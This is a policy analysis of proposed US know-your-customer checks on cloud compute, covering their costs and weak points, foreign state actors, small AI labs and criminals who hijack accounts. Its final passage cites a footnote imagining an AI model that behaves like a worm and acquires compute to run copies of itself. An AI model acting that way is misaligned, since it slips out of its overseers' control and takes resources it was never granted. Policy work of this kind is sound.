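President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that the order followed the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia entered US government networks, in part by hijacking Microsoft's cloud services. The order directed the Commerce Department to make US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented servers, storage and networks on which customers run software they choose) verify their foreign customers.

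The Department of Commerce first asked for comments in September 2021, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). It received 21 comments, and the effort stalled amid industry objections. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 revived it in October 2023 and added requirements concerning foreign resellers and AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the full proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), three months later.

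Under the proposal, every US provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program. Suppose a group like Hafnium applied for a small server. The provider would ask for a name, a street address, the place where the customer would use the server, the means and source of payment, an email address and a telephone number. If the applicant was a company, the provider would need the same details for its beneficial owners, defined as in Egan and Heim's scheme. The provider would then verify the details, with documents or by other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its program would also have to say when it would refuse, restrict or close the account of a customer it couldn't verify.

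The proposed rule set no minimum order and covered even free trials. The clauses reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* would also require the provider to log the internet addresses from which foreign customers managed their accounts, with dates and times. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Each year it would tell the department how many foreign customers it had failed to verify and when it would cut them off.

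Resellers buy cloud services in bulk and sell them on, often without recording who the final customers are. The proposal would have required US providers to deal only with foreign resellers that ran equivalent identification programs. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. A foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company would not have counted as a US provider, so some of its customers might have gone unchecked unless the subsidiary was reselling its parent's services.

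Only one part of the proposal, the duty to report AI training, depended on large amounts of compute. A provider would report any foreign customer that trained a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The proposal set no numerical threshold, and the department planned to define such models later by technical conditions, possibly including the compute used in training. Allison and Triolo write that the reports would cover the model, the expected compute, the start and end dates, and the customer's security, including past breaches that might have let someone steal the trained parameters. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Reuters that the United States couldn't have China or non-state actors training models on its clouds, according to GZERO Media's *Enter the cloud wars*, but a report would not by itself have stopped them.

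Refusal was covered separately, under "special measures". After an investigation and consultation with other departments, the Commerce Secretary could order providers to close accounts or attach conditions to them. One measure would apply to an individual foreign person with a pattern of using US cloud services for cyberattacks, or of selling them to people who did. The other would apply to customers in any country where a significant number of people did the same. Before acting, the Secretary would have to weigh the harm to legitimate business and, for a country, consider whether it had a legal assistance treaty with the United States.

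A special measure would take effect 30 days after publication, which is too slow to catch a hacker who abandons a server within days. It would work better against a reseller with a business to lose. It could also give foreign governments a reason to police their own resellers, since a measure against the country would affect every customer in it.

### Can a provider tell who is lying?

The most damaging criticism came from the president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, whose members come largely from the telecoms and technology industries. It reported in September 2023 that checks of the kind described in Executive Order 13984 "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud and web-hosting companies, quoted this in its comments and asked the department to withdraw the rule.

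ITIF says hackers could get around the check by paying with stolen cards, setting up shell companies or buying accounts that someone else had already verified. Cloud companies made much the same argument, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*. The objection is strong when the hacker needs only one small server, because a hosting company won't interview a customer who spends $5 a month and an intelligence service can forge a passport.

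The proposal also made American identities especially valuable, because providers would collect details from everyone but verify only foreigners. They would have to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American, but once satisfied they could treat the account as exempt. ITIF and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition both pointed out that a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking Americans too. If providers do check Americans, the rule costs far more than planned, and if they don't, a foreign hacker can avoid verification just by claiming to be American.

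The department acknowledged the comment that hackers are savvy enough to avoid verification but did not directly rebut it. It argued that hackers move quickly from one rented server to the next, and that investigators have no records to demand from resellers who keep none. The check might help somewhat with both problems. A group that discards servers every few days would need a steady supply of false identities, and it might reuse a payment card, a phone number or a login address. Two years of records would let investigators connect accounts that had looked unrelated. This would help more with tracing a campaign or warning later victims than with preventing the first break-in.

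There is little evidence on how large that benefit would be. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it lacked the data to put a monetary value on it. ITIF complained that almost a decade after the United States declared a national emergency over cyberattacks, the public still knew little about how hackers used American clouds. ITIF also doubted the comparison with banks, because banks can see the transactions they report as suspicious.

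Supporters cited recent breaches instead. Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, told The Record that several incidents had convinced him that China and Russia exploit the United States partly through the cloud. One was the 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers read Raimondo's email. But the official review of that intrusion blamed Microsoft's security practices, which checks on people renting servers would not have improved.

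The proposal also let a provider ask for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good program for detecting and responding to signs of abuse, such as unusual account activity or suspicious identity documents. The provider would still have to report AI training. Such a program might well work better against state hackers than the standard check, because behaviour is harder to fake than a billing address. ITIF objected that the exemption was uncertain and that the department could revoke it at any time.

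### Cost and lost customers

The department estimated that the whole rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. The lower figure assumes 20 providers with 100 new foreign accounts each, or 2,000 checks a year, which is hard to believe for an industry that includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The higher figure assumes 1,837 companies with 1,000 accounts each, or about 1.8 million checks.

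Both figures assume that a check takes 20 minutes and costs $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each KYC review. At $500, the department's 1.8 million checks would cost over $900 million. The comparison is probably unfair, since the banks' reviews took 31 to 210 days and presumably concerned large corporate clients. But even $39 is nearly eight months' revenue from a customer who pays $5 a month, so the smallest accounts might no longer be worth selling to foreigners.

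The coalition also objected to the rule's breadth. The proposal covered any service on which customers could run software that was "not predefined", but it did not define the phrase. On one reading, a blogging platform would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted to start a blog. The department had said it intended the definition to be broad because hackers use many kinds of service.

The other main worry was that law-abiding foreigners would leave. NetChoice, a trade association that represents Amazon and Google, said the rule risked "advantaging foreign competitors". ITIF expected trouble with the European Union, where officials already distrusted American access to data held by cloud companies. A group of French experts warned President Macron that the AI reports threatened privacy and trade secrets. But Allison and Triolo expected the rules to survive these complaints because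 the AI reports would at first concern only a handful of foreign companies.

The size of the loss would depend on what the customers were renting. Three American companies had about two thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2024, so a foreign lab that wanted thousands of AI chips had few alternatives, while a small business could rent a web server from many other providers. Hackers are the least likely to leave, because they want an American IP address, which a server in Frankfurt doesn't provide.

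The government made several concessions on cost. It dropped the idea of verifying national identity numbers, let each provider design a program to suit its own risks, and allowed small resellers to adopt their supplier's program. It expected to give companies a year to comply. But it refused to exempt small companies as a class, because hackers could then rent from them.

### The proposal in late 2026

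Comments on the proposal closed on April 29, 2024, and there is no clear sign that the Commerce Department has since issued a final rule or formally withdrawn it. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) still listed the proposal's status as "processing consultation" in April 2026.

Its legal basis has also weakened. The duties on foreign resellers and the requirement to report AI training came from Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump has since revoked. A further order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required agencies to find actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new AI policy and to suspend, revise or rescind them. The identity checks and special measures rest on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed and which the revocation didn't affect. So the department could still finish the part aimed at hackers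 while dropping the part about AI.

The November 2026 rule leaves this gap open because it excludes servers inside the United States. The main check on a foreign hacker who wants one is therefore still the provider's own sign-up process. When the department asked about this process in 2021, it learned that practices varied but that providers normally wanted an email address and a means of payment.

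### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia, Iran and North Korea also have government hackers who benefit from foreign addresses. Unlike China, none of the three has an industry that can make advanced AI chips, so they have to import, smuggle or rent them.

The computing power of these three countries is hard to estimate. The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates cover chips in China, and the published debate over the January 2024 proposal focused on hacking, with little on these countries' AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found 10% of computing performance outside the United States and China. That figure includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so the share of these three must be much smaller, unless the dataset missed large machines there.

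In 2021 the Russian internet company Yandex entered three machines in the Top500, a public list of supercomputers, with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips between them. An A100 does a little under a third as much arithmetic as an H100, so these machines equal about 1,200 H100s. At 40% utilisation they could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in under three months, but would need more than six years for 10^26 FLOP. The figure covers only one company in 2021 and omits anything that Russians have bought, smuggled or hidden since, so it is a poor guide to Russia's present total.

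A country with so few chips would gain much more from the same rental than China would. The table covers two rental orders, one at the threshold of the November rule and one the size of INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta. The chip stock in the second row is hypothetical and is not an estimate for any country.

| Chips already owned (H100-equivalents) | Added by renting 760 | Added by renting 5,300 |
|---|---|---|
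| China, about 1.9 million | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| A state with 10,000 | 8% | 53% |
| Yandex's three machines, 1,200 | 63% | 440% |

An effective check would therefore set back a Russian or Iranian lab more than the Chinese state, relative to what each already has. In absolute terms, Chinese companies have far more to lose, since they rent hundreds of thousands of chips abroad. But they could use Huawei's chips instead, although these are scarce and harder to use, while Russia has no comparable chipmaker.

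US sanctions have for years barred American companies from selling most services to Iran and North Korea, so a provider that recognises such a customer generally has to turn it away. The difficulty is recognising the customer. By contrast, providers could easily identify the Chinese companies that rented openly before November 2026, but were free to serve them.

North Korea is good at hiding its identity. US prosecutors have described how its IT workers used stolen American identities to get remote jobs at hundreds of US companies, helped by people in the United States who kept the workers' laptops in their homes. An organisation that can get its workers hired this way can probably open a cloud account, but getting a cluster of several thousand chips would be much harder.

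A Russian lab that wanted such a cluster would probably need a front company in a third country. Russian buyers have used such companies to import restricted electronics since 2022. The November rule may do more to prevent this through its controls on chips than through its customer check. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restores licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which include much of Central Asia and the Gulf. If those requirements keep advanced chips out of data centers in Kazakhstan, for example, a front company there can't rent them locally.

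China could undo much of this by renting chips to the other three. The operator of a Chinese data center full of Huawei chips, or smuggled Nvidia ones, has little reason to enforce American rules on a Russian customer. US officials have evidently considered this, since the January 2026 policy on H200 sales requires exporters to list the remote users in Russia and Iran whom a Chinese buyer expects to serve. It is unclear how much computing power China supplies to the three countries. Its own companies are short of chips, so helping on a large scale would mean diverting chips from them. But China could easily spare a few thousand, which could transform a small country's AI programme.

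Chinese companies already provide another kind of help by publishing their models. Yandex trained YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in 2025, starting from the parameters of one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which saved much of the computing needed to train a new one. Using a finished model can take even less. A Chinese army laboratory asked for 16 H100s, and a Russian or Iranian laboratory could do useful work with the same number. A government could smuggle in that many chips or rent them in an order too small to attract much attention.

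## Small AI labs and start-ups

A start-up that wants to train its own language model has fewer options than those governments. It has no national stock of chips to draw on, and a cluster can cost more than all the money it has raised. Small labs therefore depend on compute providers more clearly than any other actor. Most are lawful businesses or university groups, so most of the customers that checks reach most reliably are ones nobody wants to stop.

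### Renting or buying a thousand chips

Nvidia's GB300 does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. Nvidia sells it in racks of 72, so a cluster of about 1,000 chips takes 14 racks (1,008 chips). Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) puts the price of a rack at just under $5 million, based on recent purchase orders from small buyers. The largest cloud companies pay about $4 million per rack, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent*.

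The 14 racks alone would cost a small lab about $70 million. Each also needs several hundred thousand dollars of network connections. Data Gravity estimates that a rack costs about $5.7 million installed and working, or $80 million for all 14. That total excludes storage and the core switches that join the racks into one cluster. The cluster would draw about 2 megawatts and need liquid cooling, which few ordinary server rooms have. Space and power in someone else's data center would add about $4.5 million a year.

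Renting the same chips would cost the lab about $5 per chip-hour at the retail rate in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports a similar median price, $5.45, for on-demand rental of the newest chips in November 2026.

| Period of use | Buying 14 racks | Renting 1,008 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $81 million | $11 million |
| 1 year | $84 million | $44 million |
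| 2 years | $88 million | $88 million |
| 5 years | $102 million | $221 million |

So buying becomes cheaper than renting only after about two years of constant use, or sooner if rents are higher. Data Gravity found GB200 chips, the slightly older model, listed at around $10.50 an hour, and at that price buying would pay off in less than a year. Long contracts cost well below the listed price, which favours renting. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost?* (2025) reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein of $2.5 million per rack for physical infrastructure. At that rate, a lab that had to build its own site would spend another $35 million and take nearly three years to break even.

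Delivery times don't clearly favour buying or renting. Supermicro's *SYS-822GS-NB3RT-01-G2*, the sales page for a server with eight B300 chips, gives a lead time of two to three weeks, but large orders can take longer, and 1,008 chips would fill 126 of these servers. Finding a site with 2 megawatts of liquid-cooled capacity may well take longer than getting the chips. Renting was also slow in the spring of 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, and half the providers that the firm asked for just 64 H100s or H200s had sold out.

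Buying AI servers is also getting more expensive. Outlook Business' *Nvidia customers have been notified of AI server price increases exceeding 15%* says the increases apply to some systems shipped from early 2027. Fourteen of Nvidia's next-generation racks would cost about $109 million, even at the price Morgan Stanley expects the largest buyers to pay.

### What small labs train

Arcee AI, a San Francisco company with 30 employees, shows how a small lab comes to depend on rented computing power. It needed only 64 H100s when it adapted other developers' models, but then it decided to train its own. Trinity Large, released in January 2026, has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens using 2,048 B300 chips, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*. By the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token,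 the run took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking* says Arcee spent $20 million on a single 33-day training run. In Interconnects' interview *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, the company said the sum covered compute, salaries, data and everything else for four models over six months. The arithmetic supports Arcee's account, since 2,048 chips running for 33 days use 1.6 million chip-hours, which cost about $8 million at $5 per chip-hour. Buying and installing that many chips would have cost about $160 million, more than three times the just under $50 million that Arcee had raised in total.

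Academic groups often can't afford even to rent the computing power they need. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a 535-billion-parameter model in September 2026 on compute donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. The model has 23 billion active parameters and was due to be trained on 18 trillion tokens by December 1, which takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, says in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that frontier-scale computing is out of reach of most academic labs and even most commercial ones. Marin's earlier models ran on chips donated by Google. A donor of compute already knows whom it is helping, so it would learn little from a formal identity check.

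### Companies with their own data centers

Checks on rented compute don't cover companies such as Google and Meta, which train models in their own data centers. Egan and Heim wanted to keep open the option of covering in-house use, but thought the government would probably need a new executive order to do so. Without one, a scheme will miss some of the largest training runs in the world, although the companies behind them are easy to find.

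Even the biggest AI labs rent large amounts of computing power, typically under contracts of four or five years. SemiAnalysis describes deals of 50 to 100 megawatts or more, equivalent to about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s. A provider could in principle check these labs as it would check Arcee, but it would learn almost nothing, because everyone knows who they are. Its power to cut them off matters more, since a lab that lost 48,000 chips in the middle of a training run would struggle to replace them in a market where 64 are hard to find.

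In some of these deals, a large cloud company whose credit the data-center operator's lenders trust signs the contract with the operator and resells the compute to an AI lab. The operator's customer is the cloud company, so a check has to trace the resale to the lab that uses the chips.

### Are customers either tiny or huge?

Egan and Heim expected customers to fall into two groups, one using far less compute than the threshold and the other far more. Few would be near it, so the check would cause little trouble for ordinary businesses. They also expected sales negotiations to give the provider time to check large customers.

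The recent small-lab runs fit this expectation if the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Trinity Large used a little over 1% of that and Marin's model about 2.5%. But Egan and Heim suggested a starting threshold at the level of models such as GPT-4, which most estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Marin's run used an eighth of that. If experiments are counted too, they can raise the total to four times the final run, so a project like Marin's could reach half of this lower threshold and trigger the scheme's first warning.

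The way providers count compute narrows the gap further. A provider knows how many chip-hours Arcee used, but not how efficiently it used them. If the provider assumed 40% utilisation, it would estimate the Trinity Large run at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the figure calculated from the model and its data. Arcee's real utilisation seems to have been about 9%. Two things could help explain the low figure: models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token tend to be harder to train efficiently, and the 33 days may include time lost to failures.

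Cheaper computing is also bringing the old thresholds within reach of start-ups. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. At 40% utilisation, rented GB300s could perform the same number of operations for about $28 million, and 10^26 FLOP for about $140 million. A company with Arcee's funding could pay the $28 million but would have little money left.

Egan and Heim foresaw that more developers would cross the threshold over time, and proposed that the government review it regularly. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper chips also allow more harmless start-ups to cross it, which is a reason to raise it. Published training runs probably understate how many customers are near the threshold, because well-funded start-ups that keep their models closed rarely disclose how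 much compute they used.

The expectation about sales teams has held up better. SemiAnalysis reports that most rental business consists of individually negotiated contracts of at least six months, and that smaller labs usually sign for one to three years. Arcee's technology chief said it took "quite a while" to get the cluster of 2,048 chips, which would have given a provider plenty of time to ask for incorporation papers.

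Small orders can skip sales negotiations. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* offers chips up to the B300 by the hour, with no contract and a setup time of about 90 seconds. Where a negotiation does take place, it mainly establishes whether the customer can pay and reveals little about who ultimately owns the customer. The buyer may not be the user either. SemiAnalysis had heard of customers dividing up their clusters and subletting them. Arcee's model card lists another AI company, Prime Intellect, as its compute partner. If Prime Intellect had rented the chips, their owner might have dealt only with Prime Intellect.

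### What a check does to a lawful lab

Arcee would almost certainly pass the check that Egan and Heim proposed. The provider would identify the company and its owners and then supply the chips, because no obvious rule excludes Arcee.

The KYC review itself would add little to the cost of an order this size. Even $4,500, the top of the range banks reported for a review, is less than 0.1% of the $8 million the chips would cost. Delay could cost far more. A cluster of 2,048 chips costs about $246,000 a day, so leaving it idle during a 31-day review would cost the lab $7.6 million, nearly the price of the whole run. A lab that is already waiting months for its cluster should avoid this loss, because the provider can do the review in the meantime. The risk is greater for a start-up that reaches the threshold halfway through a run, because Egan and Heim would have the provider cut off any customer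 that reached it without having passed the review.

Foreign start-ups and academics would probably have more trouble, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Egan and Heim predicted a low burden because their scheme would affect only a handful of customers. That prediction doesn't apply to a scheme that covers orders of any size, such as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which never took effect. The November 2026 rule is too new to have produced good evidence.

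Some lawful customers would fit the high-risk profile. Egan and Heim suggested that the profile include companies from countries on an international blacklist for money laundering, which in August 2023 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. A medical start-up in Myanmar would then match it whatever the company did with its chips. A European lab might also match if one of its directors held a post at a Chinese university, which isn't unusual in AI research. A match would lead only to a report, but a provider might prefer to turn the customer away. Banks have often dropped whole groups of customers, such as small money-transfer firms, because checking them cost more than they brought in. When chips are scarce, a compute provider can do the same without loss because other customers are waiting.

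Export rules can also hurt a start-up that passes every check. A Malaysian company with no Chinese owners or customers would pass the identity test in the November rule, but might still wait for chips because of the separate licence requirement for its country.

### Training without a check

A lab that wanted to avoid identification could look for a small provider that asks few questions. There is no good public survey of how carefully such providers check their customers. A provider that signs customers up quickly isn't necessarily careless, and it may do more checks before it hands over a large cluster. The lab's bigger problem would be finding enough chips. With 64 H100s it could do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, less than two thirds of what training GPT-3 took in 2020. That is plenty for adapting existing models, as Arcee's early business showed, so a lab that doesn't need to train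 from scratch could avoid large orders.

Buying hardware doesn't reliably avoid a check either. Supermicro reviews and verifies orders before shipping them, and reserves the right to cancel any order. But the lab benefits from being checked only once. After delivery, nobody counts its chip-hours, and nobody can switch the chips off unless the lab keeps them in a data center whose operator can cut the power.

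The remaining option is to train a model on many people's machines over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from the biggest companies' practice of linking several of their own data centers. Such a company is still easy to identify, whereas a community training run may have no central point of control.

Chips training a model together normally exchange results after every step, and home internet connections are much too slow for that. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having each participant train its own copy of the model for 30 steps, then send only the largest changes to the model's parameters, compressed by a factor of more than 146. A validator tested whether each contribution improved the model, and a blockchain system paid participants for useful work. Anyone with the right hardware could join or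 leave.

The resulting model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described the training run as the largest of its kind. The model scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, on a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%) and lower on some tests of common sense. So the method can match the quality of ordinary training, at least at this scale.

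Each participant was expected to have at least eight B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so this was not a project for hobbyists. The published batch size and number of steps imply that on average no more than about 25 participants contributed at a time, which would be 200 chips if each had eight.

*Pluralis-8B* was closer to a true volunteer effort. According to *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards, trained this 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The training stayed close to a conventional reference run even though machines kept failing. At 40% utilisation, eight GB300s could do the same computation in about 37 days.

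The table shows how long the 1,008-chip cluster would need for each of these runs, again at 40% utilisation.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 1,008 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, over the internet | 2.6 × 10^22 | 7 hours |
| Covenant-72B, over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 days |
| Arcee, Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | 15 days |
| Marin, 535 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4 weeks |
| Reporting threshold of 2023 | 10^26 | 3 years |

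The frontier is much further away. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the largest earlier training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of models such as xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Covenant-72B used perhaps 1.7 times as much compute as the largest of those runs, which is still roughly 600 times less than Grok 4 and even further below the best models of late 2026.

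Open participation also makes a training run hard to hide. Each participant in the Covenant run had to hold a full copy of the model, so the organisers could not have kept it secret. The organisers also relied on storage from Cloudflare, an American company that could have closed their accounts. A lab that only wants to avoid paperwork might accept these drawbacks, but it could rent the same amount of computing for about $670,000.

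A run like Covenant's would need about 210 times as many chips, or some 42,000 B200s, to reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time. Few people outside the data-center business own eight B200s, so the organisers would probably have to get most of the chips from compute providers, in more than 5,000 small lots.

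## Criminal groups that use stolen or false accounts

Small orders are enough for most criminals too, and many never place an order. They take over the cloud account of a business that has already passed the provider's checks, use its computing power and leave the business to pay. These groups want the computing power itself, to use or sell, whereas government hackers rent servers mainly for their addresses.

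### What criminals use compute for

Fraud needs very little compute. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so writing a million fraudulent emails of 500 tokens each with a 30-billion-parameter model would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 could do that in three and a half days at only 10% utilisation, for about $420 in rent. A criminal who uses a model to help write malware may need longer sessions, but would still need far fewer than the 760 H100s at which the November 2026 rule starts to apply. Some criminals need no provider, because they can run an open-weight model on their own computer.

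Cryptocurrency mining has no such limit, because miners earn coins by doing calculations for a cryptocurrency's network, and more machines earn more coins. But mining on rented servers can easily cost more than it earns. In 2021, Charles Parks, an Omaha man who promoted himself online as a crypto influencer, took more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers and used it to mine just under $1 million of cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York (*Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*). Each dollar of computing produced less than 29 cents of cryptocurrency, so the scheme was profitable only because Parks didn't pay for the computing.

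Criminals also resell access to AI models, a trade that security researchers call LLMjacking. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes an underground marketplace that advertised stolen access on Telegram and Discord, took payment through PayPal or in cryptocurrency, and required no technical skill from its customers.

Those customers were buying the use of a model, not renting chips. Someone who sends requests to a model through its maker's website is the AI company's customer. The AI company may rent its chips from a compute provider, but under Egan and Heim's scheme the provider would check the AI company, not its users, so the AI company has to identify them itself. Unlike a compute provider, it can normally see the requests and refuse to answer them. Large cloud companies both rent out chips and sell access to models, so a single hijacked account can give a criminal either.

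### Hijacked accounts in 2025 and 2026

On November 2, 2025, attackers began using stolen login details to mine cryptocurrency on the accounts of Amazon Web Services customers. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, the mining software was running within ten minutes of the break-in. The attackers wanted servers with AI chips as well as ordinary ones, and tried to use as much computing power as each account's limits allowed. AWS gives no figure for the losses.

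In May 2026, criminals took over a cloud account and used it to send nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes, before limits on the request rate slowed them. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) summarises the case from a report by CrowdStrike, a security company. The requests varied in length and went to several models, and many seemed to come from the criminals' own customers.

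The clearest figures on losses come from small businesses that used Google's Gemini models. Their programs used an API key, a string of characters that Google uses to determine which customer to bill. In February 2026, someone used a small Mexican development company's key to run up $82,314 in charges in about two days, compared with the company's normal spending of $180 a month, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026).

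Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, had set a Google Cloud budget of about $7 but woke up to a bill of about $18,400. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker had sent more than 60,000 requests through an app Davies had published months earlier, which works out to about 30 cents per request. At that price, the two-minute burst in the CrowdStrike case would have cost about $60,000, though prices vary a lot with the model and the length of the request.

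These bills can ruin a small company, but they represent little compute by the standards of AI training. At $5 per H100-hour, $82,314 would rent about 340 H100s for two days. Parks's $3.5 million would rent about 120 for eight months, or 1% of the chip-hours needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

### A verified customer and an unknown user

A check at sign-up would not have stopped the hijackers. If Google had collected the Mexican company's incorporation papers, identified its owners and checked their names against every sanctions list, the information would have been accurate and the thief would still have had the key. Stricter checks could make the problem worse, since criminals who find it harder to open accounts under false names have more reason to steal real customers' accounts.

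Parks's case supports KYC more strongly, because he opened his accounts himself. He registered them under various names and email addresses, some belonging to companies he actually ran. He told one provider he was building an online training business for 10,000 simultaneous students, and he persuaded the providers to raise his limits. When they asked about odd usage and unpaid bills, he deflected their questions. A provider that verified the owners of each company might have found that Parks was behind several accounts and refused to open another while he owed it money. He could still have gone to a different provider, unless the two shared information.

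The providers also had a stronger reason to investigate Parks, because the unpaid bills were their loss. When criminals hijack an account, the bill goes to the customer first. Google seems to have eventually waived Davies's charges, but the Mexican company had received no relief by early March.

### Alerts, limits and monitoring

A hijacker often behaves very differently from the account's owner. The Mexican company's spending rose from about $6 to about $41,000 a day, which even a crude alarm would detect. In the Gemini cases, however, the warnings came too late or didn't stop anything. Two more examples come from victims' posts on Google's developer forum, *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* and *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*.

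| Victim | Charges | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Davies, Australia | $18,400 | The alert came the next morning, after about $7,000 of card charges |
| Developer with an exposed key | $6,000 | The alert worked, but charges continued until Google's system suspended the project |
| Family tyre shop, Brazil | $14,000 | The billing data took 10 hours to appear |

When charges from the attack passed $1,000, Google's system automatically moved Davies's account from a $2,000 spending limit to a higher tier with a limit of at least $20,000. Automatic increases are convenient for businesses that are growing quickly, but they also let a thief run up much larger charges.

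A fixed cap would have kept the losses small. But it would also shut down a legitimate company's service if demand suddenly surged, which may be why providers prefer alerts. Tom's Hardware reported that one of the Mexican developers suggested a compromise: the provider would temporarily freeze an account when usage looked abnormal and let customers set a cap for each key. Google has since promised to block leaked keys and warn their owners, according to one of the forum posts. These measures should do more against this kind of theft than any identity check.

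Payment checks help mainly against people like Parks, who run up bills and don't pay them. A hijacked account usually has a genuine card attached, so the payments go through until the money runs out. Davies's card ran out of funds, but further charges came through while he was talking to Google's support staff.

Monitoring how customers use their accounts looks more promising. AWS says its software detected the mining campaign partly because the logins came from unusual places and the servers contacted known mining sites. CrowdStrike says each request can look legitimate while the speed and pattern of the requests reveal the attacker. Morin advises companies to have security staff, as well as accountants, look at any sudden rise in AI spending.

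There are no good figures on how often any of this works. AWS calls its detection highly effective, but it sells the product and doesn't say how many hijacked accounts the software missed. CrowdStrike, which also sells security software, reports that criminal activity aimed at cloud systems rose 171% in the year to June 2026, though some of that increase could come from better detection.

### What bank KYC has achieved

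Banks have been checking their customers for decades, so their poor results are the best available guide to what compute KYC might do against criminals. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), finds that the controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. In the underlying figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or over $100 for every dollar intercepted. A United Nations estimate from 2011 put the success rate at 0.2%, according to interest.co.nz. Egan and Heim cite similar compliance costs of $274 billion worldwide in 2022, including $41 billion in the United States.

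The 0.1% figure is a rough estimate. Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and that his findings can't be definitive. The figure also measures the whole system, including the police and the courts, so it can't isolate the effect of identity checks. And it counts only the money that authorities seize, which leaves out crimes deterred because the money would have been too hard to launder, and cases that prosecutors won with the help of bank records. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, agree that effectiveness is hard to measure, but they conclude that the system is expensive and seems far from effective, and they propose ways to improve it. Even if the true effect were ten times Pol's estimate, about 99% of the money would get through.

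It is unclear whether compute KYC would do better or worse than this, and the answer probably depends on the crime. Money laundering involves large sums, so a criminal has to get past the banks again and again. (Parks split up his transfers to stay below the banks' reporting threshold.) Fraud needs so little compute that a single account may be enough. If a provider refused nine out of ten false applications, a fraudster who made 20 independent attempts would still have an 88% chance of getting at least one account:

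1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

The attempts would not be fully independent, because a provider might notice that a card or telephone number had been used before. But the fraudster can try other providers.

The same check would hurt miners and resellers much more, because their income depends on how much computing they can get. If they relied on false accounts, refusing nine out of ten applications could cut that income by up to 90%. The check would not stop them from hijacking accounts, though, which seems to be the usual method in the recent cases.

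### AI agents that obtain compute

Egan and Heim suggested in 2023 that the user of the compute might be an AI model. In a footnote, they imagined one that behaved like a computer worm and tried to get more compute, for example to run copies of itself. They wanted providers to make sure that anyone who gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

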